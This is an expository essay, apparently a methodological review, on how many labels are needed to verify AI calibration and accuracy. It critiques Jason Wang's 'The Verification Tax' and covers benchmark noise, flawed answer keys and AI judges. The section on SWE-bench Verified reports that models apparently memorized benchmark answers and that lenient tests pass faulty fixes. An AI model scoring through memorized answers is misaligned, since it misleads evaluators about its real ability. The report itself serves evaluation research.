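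The two answers come from different theorems. Setting the standard error √(ε/m) equal to ε gives m = 1/ε, the number of samples needed to detect a gap that is the same for all of the model's answers. Setting the floor (Lε/m)^(1/3) equal to ε gives m = L/ε², the number needed to estimate the ECE when the gap can vary. If both were right, the number of samples needed to estimate calibration would grow faster than the number needed to measure accuracy as models improved. However, the second calculation assumes that confidence scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

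### Accurate models use a narrow band of scores

A model that is rarely wrong cannot spread its scores that widely and stay close to calibrated. In a calibrated model, the average stated chance of error equals the error rate, ε, so at most a tenth of the answers can have a stated chance above 10ε. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, at least 90% of the confidences must be 0.99 or higher. Nearly all the scores therefore lie in a band just below 1, with a width w of the same order as ε. Wang's lower bound also requires a narrow band, because a window centered on 1 − ε extends past 1 if it is wider than 2ε.

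If the auditor divides only this band into B bins, each bin is w/B wide and cancelling can hide at most Lw/B. The noise is still √(εB/m), since the same labels fall into the same number of bins. The two errors now balance at

(Lwε/m)^(1/3)

When w = ε, the floor is (Lε²/m)^(1/3). Setting it equal to ε gives m = L/ε, so m grows as 1/ε and Wang's two answers agree. Wang tracks w in the middle steps of the proof but treats it as a constant in the final formula.

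The difference is large for accurate models. The table shows both calculations for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and L = 1, leaving out constants as Wang does:

| | Scores spread from 0 to 1 | Scores in a band of width ε |
|---|---|---|
| Floor with 14,042 labels | 0.0041 (about 4 times ε) | 0.00041 (about 0.4 times ε) |
| Labels for a floor equal to ε | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels for a floor of ε/10 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

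The 0.0041 in the first column cannot be a true floor for a model that is overconfident at every level. Such a model's ECE is at most 0.001, so an auditor who reported an ECE of zero without looking at any data would be off by no more than that. A few answers will have scores outside the band, but they have little effect. Even if those scores spread as widely as the error rate allows, an auditor who uses narrower bins near certainty gets a floor only about twice as high at this error rate.

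To estimate the ECE to within a fraction r of the error rate, an auditor needs enough labels to expect about L/r³ failures, however rare failures are. Estimating the error rate with the same relative precision takes about 1/r² expected failures. For 10% precision and L = 1, that is 1,000 failures for the ECE and 100 for the error rate. When a model improves, the auditor has to label more answers to find the same number of failures, but this applies equally to both estimates, so verifying calibration still takes ten times as many labels as measuring accuracy.

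This calculation doesn't apply to an accurate model that is badly underconfident, such as one that is right 99.9% of the time but always states 70% confidence. Its scores are far outside the band, but a few dozen labels would be enough to detect the problem, because its accuracy and average confidence differ by about 30 points.

A more serious possibility is that L grows as models improve. If it grew in proportion to 1/ε, the required sample size would again scale as 1/ε². At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would have to be able to swing between overconfidence and underconfidence about a thousand times within the top thousandth of the confidence scale. Sun and colleagues limit how much accuracy can change between two scores by the share of answers that lie between them, rather than the distance between the scores. This assumption would permit such swings if auditors kept its constant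 fixed. But Sun and colleagues also assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which rules out repeated swings of that size.

Nobody has measured L well in the band that matters. Wang estimated it by dividing the confidence scale into 20 equal bins and comparing neighbouring ones. On MMLU, 77% to 92% of scores, depending on the model, were above 0.99 and fell into the top bin, so the estimate depends on the minority of answers in the lower bins. The results are also unstable. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B on MMLU, one of Wang's tables lists L as 2.45 and another lists it as 5.00, the highest value the procedure allows.

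### The verification horizon

Wang also uses the floor to predict a model size beyond which meaningful verification becomes impossible. Verification counts as meaningful while the floor is below the error rate. If the error rate is c₀N^(−α) for a model with N parameters, and M labels are available, this holds for models smaller than

N* = (c₀²M/L)^(1/(2α))

Wang sets α to one half and c₀ to 1, citing the Chinchilla scaling law, with L = 1 and 14,000 labels. The formula gives N* = 14,000 parameters. One of the paper's tables gives this number, but the main text gives 10 million. Both are far below the size of current models, so Wang concludes that every frontier system is past the horizon.

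The scaling law is wrong by a much larger factor than the discrepancy between those two figures. With these settings, it predicts an error rate of 1.6 in a million for a model with 405 billion parameters. Wang measured 16% for Llama-3.1-405B, about 100,000 times higher. Using the measured rate reverses the conclusion, because the floor of 0.025 is well below 0.16 and about 55 labels would have been enough by Wang's criterion. With L = 1, MMLU would be too small only for models with error rates below 0.84%, or below about 1 in 14,000 if their scores lie in a narrow band.

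Wang's argument that regulators cannot get enough labels has a similar problem. In an illustrative case based on the EU AI Act, a medical system has a 5% error rate, and the auditor must measure its ECE to within 0.02 in each of ten demographic groups, the smallest of which makes up 5% of patients. The floor formula requires 6,250 labels per group, so the auditor must label 125,000 randomly drawn cases to get enough from the smallest group. Wang multiplies this by ten for the groups and gets 1.25 million, more than the roughly 707,000 labeled images in three public chest X-ray collections. But the same 125,000 cases also include enough patients from the nine larger groups, so multiplying by ten counts the same cases repeatedly. The existing collections would therefore be large enough if they resembled the cases the system handles.

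### What the floor means for measured results

Wang compares the MMLU floor for calibration with a floor for accuracy and concludes that calibration is about 4.7 times harder to verify. The text gives the calibration floor as 0.028, but the formula and one of the paper's own tables give 0.025, which reduces the ratio to about 4.1. A deeper problem is that the accuracy floor of 0.006 is two standard errors, a margin with a known probability, whereas the calibration floor is a rate with its constant left out. That constant could make the calibration floor several times larger or smaller. Futami and Fujisawa's guarantee, which includes the constants, is 0.11 for the same number of questions, over four times the 0.025 from Wang's formula.

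The measured results are more precise than the floor would suggest. Wang reports an ECE of 0.118 for Llama-3.1-405B on MMLU, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.124. That is a margin of less than 0.006, about a fifth of the floor. Wang obtained the interval by repeatedly resampling the questions, which measures noise but not the error from wide bins. Still, the main reason for the precision lies in how these models are miscalibrated:

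| Model on MMLU | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.96 | 0.840 | 0.12 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.98 | 0.835 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.99 | 0.727 | 0.263 | 0.262 |

The ECE is almost the same as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the models are overconfident nearly everywhere. When every gap has the same sign, taking absolute values doesn't change the size of the average gap, and an auditor can estimate the ECE as a difference between two averages, with an ordinary standard error of about 0.003 here. Even when the gaps have mixed signs, the size of this difference is a lower limit on the ECE, so it is a simple way to show that a model is badly calibrated.

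The noise floor matters more after a developer has corrected the general overconfidence, because the remaining gaps may go in both directions. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.012 for an image classifier after temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number. In the abstract, Wang describes this result as below the noise floor. This warning is fair if the remaining gaps can take any smooth shape. But if they come only from a slightly wrong choice of that single number, the error shrinks with the square root of m, as Wang acknowledges in the appendix. Wang says there that this makes the estimate about 20 times more data-efficient with 10,000 labels, but the appendix's formula gives an error only about 40% smaller.

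Another calculation in Wang's appendix shows that the smallest improvement MMLU can confirm depends heavily on which theorem applies. In it, a developer repeatedly halves a model's ECE, starting from 0.10, and the standard-error formula determines when MMLU can no longer confirm the improvement. At an error rate of 5%, it can still confirm an improvement of 0.003. The paper's main text puts the floor for a model of that accuracy at 0.016 or more and recommends treating smaller differences as ties.

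### Other ways to measure calibration

Much of the difficulty comes from the ECE itself, and auditors can reduce the number of labels they need by squaring the gap in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. Noise then raises the total by an amount they can estimate and subtract. No exact correction is known for absolute values. Kumar and colleagues proposed an approximate one in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), but they proved faster convergence only for the squared version. They also warned that noise can inflate the ECE by different amounts for different models, which makes comparisons unreliable.

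Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the corrected squared gaps in *T-Cal* to test whether a model is miscalibrated at all. In one of their examples, the uncorrected total is lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a perfectly calibrated one, and the correction removes this reversal. When the gap is smooth in Wang's sense and each answer is either right or wrong, their test needs about 1/δ^2.5 labels to detect an ECE of δ, compared with the 1/δ³ needed to estimate it. They proved that no test can do better, and that no test works if the gap can change arbitrarily fast.

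The test assumes that scores are spread fairly evenly across the range, but the MMLU scores are not. Passing it means only that the auditor found no significant evidence of miscalibration. A lower measured ECE also doesn't guarantee a pass. When Lee and colleagues tested several classifiers whose confidences they had corrected on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, they rejected calibration for one with a measured ECE of 0.62% but not for another with 1.13%.

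The smooth calibration error takes fewer labels to estimate than the ECE. To compute it, the auditor gives each confidence level a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights may not change faster than the confidence does. The smooth calibration error is the largest weighted average of the gaps that such weights can produce. Without the limit on how fast the weights change, the auditor could match each weight to the sign of its gap, and the result would be the ECE. Smooth weights can't follow the noise from bin to bin, so an auditor can estimate the smooth calibration error to within δ using about 1/δ² labels, the same rate as for accuracy.

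Expected calibration error (ECE) and smooth calibration error can differ greatly. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.70 and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.71 and are right 81% of the time. The ECE is 0.10, but the smooth calibration error is only 0.0005. The smooth measure's weights for the two groups can differ by at most 0.01, so the overconfidence in the first group nearly cancels the underconfidence in the second.

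In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues argued that the ECE is the misleading measure in cases like this. They proposed judging a model by its distance from calibration, the smallest average change to its confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the example, changing every confidence to 0.705 would do this, so the distance is at most 0.005. They excluded the ECE from their list of acceptable measures because such a small change takes it from 0.10 to zero. They included the smooth calibration error because it gives upper and lower limits on the distance.

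The distance itself is very hard to estimate. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proved that estimating it to a precision of δ takes a number of labels that grows at least as fast as √N/δ, where N is the number of possible inputs. For a system with a trillion equally likely prompts and a precision of 0.01, that is around 100 million labels, ignoring constant factors. About 1/δ³ labels are enough to ensure that the measured distance is not much too high, so a large measured distance is good evidence of miscalibration, but a small one is not evidence of calibration. Even with complete knowledge of the data, computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected.

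Some related measures are easier to test than others. Qiao reports that Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues showed in 2024 that auditors can efficiently test a relaxed version called the lower distance. A separate group proved in 2026 that testing another version, the upper distance, again requires a number of labels that grows with the square root of the number of inputs when the auditor sees only confidences and outcomes.

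The table compares the costs, leaving out constants and the effect of the error rate:

| What the auditor wants to know | Labels needed for precision δ | If δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 1/δ² | 10,000 |
| Smooth calibration error | 1/δ² | 10,000 |
| Whether the ECE is zero or at least δ | 1/δ^2.5 | 100,000 |
| ECE | 1/δ³ | 1,000,000 |
| Distance from calibration | at least √(number of inputs)/δ | depends on the number of inputs |

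For very accurate models, the smooth calibration error takes fewer labels to estimate partly because it measures less. If a model is right 99.9% of the time and its scores lie in a band 0.001 wide, the weights can change by only 0.001 across the band. The measure therefore shows little more than whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. It would not show whether answers with 99.95% confidence are more reliable than answers with 99.85%, which someone would need to know to decide which answers to check. An auditor can recover that information by letting the weights change faster near certainty, in proportion to 1/ε. Estimating this version to within a fraction r of the error rate takes about 1/(r²ε) labels, the same as estimating the error rate itself.

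## Can benchmarks still tell the best models apart?

Buyers and regulators often care more about which of two models has the lower error rate than about either model's exact rate. They usually compare models using benchmarks, which test every model on the same fixed questions. If two models both have an error rate near ε on n questions, noise in both scores contributes to the gap between them, giving it a standard error of √(2ε(1 − ε)/n). The gap is significant at the usual 95% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

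HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. For models that get about half of them right, Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points. (Sida Wang works at Meta and is not the Jason Wang who wrote *The Verification Tax*.)

### Comparing answers question by question

Auditors can do better than this if they have each model's result on every question. In this invented example, model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 415:

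| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 385 | 15 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Model B leads model A by 3 percentage points on the same 500 questions. Both models succeeded or both failed on 455 of them, so those questions don't show which model is better. On the other 45, B was right 30 times and A 15 times. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 45 tosses would split at least that unevenly only 3.6% of the time, so B's lead is statistically significant at the 5% level. An auditor who treated the two scores as independent would miss this, because the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points and the lead would look like noise.

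This is McNemar's test. The standard error of the paired gap is about √(d/n), where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and n is the number of questions. Here d is 0.09, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. To get that precision from separate scores, the auditor would need more than three times as many questions.

Because d, the rate at which two systems disagree, matters so much, a smaller gap can be stronger evidence than a larger one. In the video experiments of *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain from injecting evidence was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from selecting different frames. Both comparisons used the same number of questions, but the systems in the first disagreed much less often.

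An auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 standard errors, which is 3.8 points in the example. The chance falls to about 60% if the true gap is 3 points.

An auditor needs at least six disagreements between two models to find a significant difference, however closely the models agree. If the models are equally good, the chance that one of them wins all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With only five disagreements, the chance is 6.3%, which is above the 5% cutoff. The smallest gap that can be significant on n questions is therefore 6/n, and once a model fails fewer than six questions, no later model can do significantly better on that test.

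Most pairs of models disagree more than this minimum. Sida Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's score. The table uses that rule for two models with scores near 80%:

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest significant gap, separate scores | Same questions, typical pair | Same questions, lowest possible |
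|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 8.7 points | 6.1 points | 3.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 |

Part of the remaining noise comes from the models, which may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's calculations, a test with 198 questions can detect a gap of about 13 points between two models 80% of the time, or a gap of 7.5 points if each model answers every question ten times.

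Miller also calculated that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggested that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The figure of 969 applies only if the auditor has removed all the randomness in the answers. With one right-or-wrong answer per question and Miller's other assumptions unchanged, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 questions.

Sida Wang found that pairing and averaging together lower the smallest significant gap on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. One run led the other by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. After Wang averaged each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead was 3.5 standard errors. Repeating a benchmark requires no new questions, but if humans grade the answers, they have to grade the answers from every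 repeat.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library that automates these comparisons, notes that "every routine it implements is decades old". Evaluation practice still lags behind these methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and reaching the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as many questions.

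### How much of the leaderboard is a tie?

In *The Verification Tax*, Jason Wang used published scores to make 64 comparisons between pairs of models on four benchmarks. In 15 of them (23%), the gap between the two scores was either below Wang's threshold for significance (12) or marginal (3). Wang concluded that the top of the leaderboard is "in substantial part, a tie", although the other 49 gaps were clear.

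The threshold, 2√(ε(1 − ε)/n), is too low for comparing separate scores because it omits the factor of √2 needed when both scores are noisy. It is close to Sida Wang's rule for paired comparisons, but those require knowing which questions each model got right, and published scores don't include that. Adding the √2 raises the HumanEval threshold from 6.6 points to 9.4, so more of the comparisons might fall below it.

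Another of Wang's results errs in the opposite direction. Wang writes that no two of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are statistically distinguishable on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o differs from Claude by 5.7 points and from Gemini by 6.9, both under the threshold of 7.1. Claude and Gemini must therefore differ by either 1.2 points or 12.6. A gap of 1.2 would put them at the top of Wang's list of the closest comparisons, where they don't appear. A gap of 12.6 is significant even for separate scores, where the threshold is about 10 points, so Wang should have counted this pair as distinguishable.

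Wang compared three models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In 132 of the 171 comparisons (77%), the gap between two models fell below the floor, and in 37 subjects Wang could not rank any of the models. But these are gaps in accuracy, and Wang compared them with the floor for calibration error, which is much higher than the floor for accuracy. In high school macroeconomics, for example, the best model scored 89% and the worst 78% on 390 questions. Wang marks this gap as noise because it is below the calibration floor of 13.7 points, but the gap is about four standard errors wide.

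Wang gives details for the 20 largest subjects and marks the largest gap as noise in 15 of them. Five of those 15 gaps are significant by the ordinary test for separate scores, although that test is somewhat lenient when applied to the largest of three gaps. A paired test might show that more of them are significant. The 77% is therefore too high an estimate of the share of accuracy comparisons that are noise.

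These comparisons also mostly cover models from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about how far apart the leading models of late 2026 are.

### Small groups

Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects leaves about 250 questions in each, so the margin of error for a subject is about 7.5 times as wide as for the whole test. Auditors have the same problem when they check whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. If a group makes up 5% of cases, an auditor needs about 20 random cases to get one from that group. Estimating a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 labeled cases from the group, which requires a random sample of about 9,100.

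Jason Wang's example based on the EU AI Act applies the same factor of 20 to calibration. Wang chose the two-point precision and calls the settings "illustrative". The Act sets no such figure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to declare that level in the instructions for use.

The factor of 20 also applies only when auditors label cases at random. If they can tell which cases belong to the group before labeling, they can label more of them. Suppose a system fails on 10% of cases in the small group and 5% of all others. To detect the difference with 80% reliability, an auditor needs about 5,800 random cases. Labeling equal numbers from inside and outside the group reduces the total to about 860.

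### Errors in the answer key

More questions don't help when the answers used for grading are wrong. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the grading is mistaken on a share v of questions, regardless of how the model answers. The model appears to fail when it is wrong and the grading is correct, or when it is right and the grading is mistaken:

measured error = ε(1 − v) + (1 − ε)v = v + ε(1 − 2v)

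As ε approaches zero, the measured error approaches v. An auditor who knew v could correct for it, but v is usually uncertain. Epoch AI's guide *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of that benchmark's problems had errors. That range is wider than most gaps between leading models' scores.

Comparisons between models are less affected, because v adds the same amount to both measured error rates and cancels out of the gap. But the gap still shrinks to 1 − 2v times its true size. If v is 10%, a 2-point gap appears as 1.6 points, and a paired test needs about 1.6 times as many questions to detect it. This increase would be tolerable if the mistakes affected all models alike.

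SWE-bench Verified can no longer tell the best models apart. Each problem gives a model a description of a real software bug, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

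Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the top model's failures would have come from the tests.

But models do pass some of these problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out. The model seemed to have memorized it from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and got all three to reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or the original human fixes. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore mean that a model has seen more of the answers, and comparing models doesn't remove this advantage.

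Tests can also pass work they should reject. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the original software projects to review AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed the automated tests. When tests pass faulty work, the measured error rate is lower than the true one.

Benchmark makers have tried to correct their answer keys. SWE-bench Verified came from one such attempt, in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier test and OpenAI kept 500. Better models make some of the remaining mistakes easier to find, because a larger share of their failures come from flawed questions. OpenAI's audit found its 82 flawed problems by checking only 138 of the 500. But reviewing failures can't uncover tests that are too lenient, because those tests let wrong solutions pass.

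In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. That left 43, of which 41 are private.

### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

Three months later, Tier 4 was no longer useful for ranking the best models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a Tier 4 score of 98%, or about one failure. A later model would need at least six fewer failures for the improvement to be statistically significant, so none can be shown to be better on this test. OpenAI also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

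FrontierMath's Tier 4 was too small for fine comparisons even when it was hard for models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 it didn't. This 30-point difference was not statistically significant. With the 41 private problems that remain, two models' scores must differ by at least 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

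SWE-bench Verified has lost credibility for a different reason. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and milder signs than on Verified that models had seen the answers.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests so that no single one decides the ranking. In September 2026, Epoch's *AI in math* listed index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164, so which model is best depends on the work. Combining tests reduces the noise from having few questions, but it doesn't remove any bias that the tests share.

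Another approach is to use problems that nobody has solved. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, or up to about $20,000 per system. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), which is too few to show that it is better than even a system that solved none.

The new test may also be useful only briefly. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems at once, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Epoch AI also warns that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by reproducing them.

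A test of open problems can still be informative about a single model. Sida Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But an auditor learns almost nothing from failures on such problems, and once several models solve some of them, comparing the models takes as many problems as it would on any other test. Wang suggests that small, hard tests will need to give more information per problem than a single pass or fail.

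In a May 2026 newsletter that Epoch AI lists as "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", Greg Burnham argued that new tests must give up at least one of four things: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts' advantage over the models. Without easy grading, someone must judge each answer, and fewer people are qualified to do so when the problems are beyond human experts.

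## Can AI judges replace human labels?

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's outputs in place of a human or an answer key. It can score far more outputs than any team of experts, which makes it appealing when human labels are scarce. Its value depends on how often it is wrong compared with the model it is judging, and an auditor still needs human labels to find that out.

### Auditing with no labels at all

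In *The Verification Tax*, Wang argues that testing without labels provides "exactly zero information" about calibration. The proof is a two-point argument that compares two worlds with the same questions, answers and stated confidences. The model is perfectly calibrated in one world, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, while in the other its accuracy and confidence differ by 1, so its ECE is 1. An auditor without labels sees identical data in both worlds, so any estimate of the ECE is off by at least 1/2 in one of them, however many questions the auditor asks.

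The second world can't exist as Wang describes it. The proof defines the gap as accuracy minus confidence and sets it to 1 for answers whose confidence is near 1 − ε. If the model is 90% confident, its accuracy would have to be 190%.

The argument still works with a smaller gap. If every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the model's average confidence, and if every answer is right, it equals one minus that average. One of these is always at least 1/2, while the ECE is 0 if the model is perfectly calibrated, so a method that can't distinguish these cases without labels can be off by at least 1/4. The limit is exactly 1/4 for a model that always states 50% confidence, because its ECE is at most 1/2 and an auditor who reports 1/4 without looking at any data is never off by more than 1/4. For a model that always states 90% confidence, the limit is 0.45.

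This result is a worst case over every world that the assumptions allow, including worlds with different facts. Suppose the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The proof allows that answer to be right in one world and wrong in another. A judge with some knowledge of geography can rule out the second world without any labels from the audit. But the judge can't prove its own reliability, because its verdicts would look the same if its knowledge were wrong.

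Wang extends the result to AI judges and to self-consistency checks, which ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. The claim that these methods provide zero information is too strong. If a model gives two incompatible answers to a question, at least one is wrong, whatever the correct answer is. Similarly, if two models disagree on 10% of questions, their error rates must add to at least 10%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both answers may contain the same mistake.

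The supporting experiment is also weak. Wang grouped answers into bins by confidence and tested whether confidence was correlated with the size of the calibration gap. Eight of the ten correlations in the paper's table are not significant, which Wang presents as support for the theorem. But the listed values imply that these tests used between three and nine bins, and that at least three tests used only three bins. Three bins can come in six orders, two of which are perfectly sorted, so even a perfect correlation would appear by chance a third of the time. With nine bins, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant.

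One of the two significant correlations comes from a run in which Llama-4-Maverick supposedly got all 701 questions wrong on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a scoring fault is the more likely explanation. Wang attributes the exceptions to extreme miscalibration, with an ECE above 0.6, but the other correlation comes from HellaSwag, where no model in the table has an ECE above 0.17. On MMLU, Wang also found that the models' confidence did predict accuracy, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.95, so it helped to show which answers were right.

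Garg and colleagues used such signals to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Their method starts with labeled cases from a familiar setting. If the model is right on 90% of them, the auditor finds the confidence threshold that 90% of its answers exceed. The predicted accuracy in the new setting is the share of unlabeled answers that exceed the same threshold. The method predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every possible change of setting, so an auditor who uses one relies on an assumption about what has changed.

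### Combining a few labels with many judgments

A safer approach is to collect a small number of human labels and use them to correct the judge. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 100,000 outputs as failures. Humans label another 1,000 outputs and find that 10% are failures, while the judge flags 12.5% of the same outputs. The judge's rate is 2.5 percentage points too high on these, so the auditor subtracts this from 12% and estimates a failure rate of 9.5%.

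Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With m labeled outputs and N outputs that only the judge has scored, the estimate is

judge's failure rate on the N outputs + (human failure rate − judge's failure rate) on the m outputs

The judge's bias cancels out on average, however large it is. Writing J for the judge's verdict on an output and H for the human label (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), the variance of the estimate is

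Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/m

Extra judgments shrink only the first term. The second depends on how closely the judge matches the humans, and a poor judge can make the estimate noisier than one based on the labels alone. The auditor can prevent this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, λ, chosen to minimize the variance.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much this can save. With the best weight and unlimited judgments, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what the labels alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between J and H. The judge is therefore worth as much as multiplying the number of labels by

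1/(1 − ρ²)

They proved that no other unbiased method can do better when verdicts are pass or fail and the auditor samples cases at random.

Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 1/2 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, so such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. To see why, suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 outputs. A judge no more accurate than the model gives at least 100 wrong verdicts, each of which is either a missed failure or a false alarm. If it catches 70 failures and misses 30, it must raise at least 70 false alarms. However many failures it catches, it raises at least as many false alarms, so at most half of its flags are correct. When failures are rare, ρ² is roughly the share of failures the judge catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct, so it can't be much more than 1/2.

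Suppose, for example, that a test has two options per question and the judge flags any answer that differs from its own. The model and the judge are each wrong on 10% of the questions, but never on the same ones. The judge correctly flags the 10% that the model gets wrong and wrongly flags the 10% that it gets wrong itself. The covariance of J and H is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08, and their variances are 0.16 and 0.09, so

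ρ² = 0.08²/(0.16 × 0.09) ≈ 0.44

With the judge, 1,000 human labels therefore give the same precision as 1,800 without it. This assumes the judge's labels get the best weight, which here is 1/2. At full weight, the judge would not reduce the number of human labels needed, because Var(H − J) is 0.09, the same as the variance of the human labels alone.

### When the model outgrows the judge

The saving depends mainly on how the judge's error rate compares with the model's. In the two-option example, if the model is wrong on a share ε of questions and the judge on a separate share j, each label is worth (1 − ε)(1 + ε/j). The table shows what happens when a model improves while the judge remains wrong on 2% of questions:

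| Model's error rate | Share of the judge's flags that are real | What each label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 5.4 |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.05 |

A judge that saves over four-fifths of the labels for a weak model saves almost none for a very good one. Upgrading the judge helps, but if judges and models improve at the same pace, the saving stays near a factor of two. That doesn't offset the growth in labels needed for the same relative precision. To save more, the auditor needs a judge that is better at the task than the model. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can cut the labels needed by at most a factor of four.

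An auditor who relies on the judge without the correction may rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. The judge agrees with A on the 80 that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, so it gives A a score of 95. It gives B only 90, although B is better, because a model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

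Something similar happens on real tests. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to judge the ten best models on a mid-2024 leaderboard, the ranking changed substantially, though it didn't reverse. They also showed that high agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge agrees with humans on 95% of each model's outputs, its score for a model can be up to five points too high or too low, so it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than ten points. For models two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

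In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings in labels were usually well below the theoretical limit. On MMLU, AI judges less than doubled the value of each label in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. This was true even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3-70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot replies, GPT-4's judgments came close to doubling the value of the labels for some models but never did. The researchers also report that the gain in earlier work by others rarely exceeded 50%.

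A judge can also give the probability that an answer is right instead of a plain verdict, which preserves information about doubtful cases. When Llama-3.1-405B gave probabilities on MMLU, the savings in human labels rose for every model it judged. They slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. Dorner and colleagues extended the factor-of-two limit to probability scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

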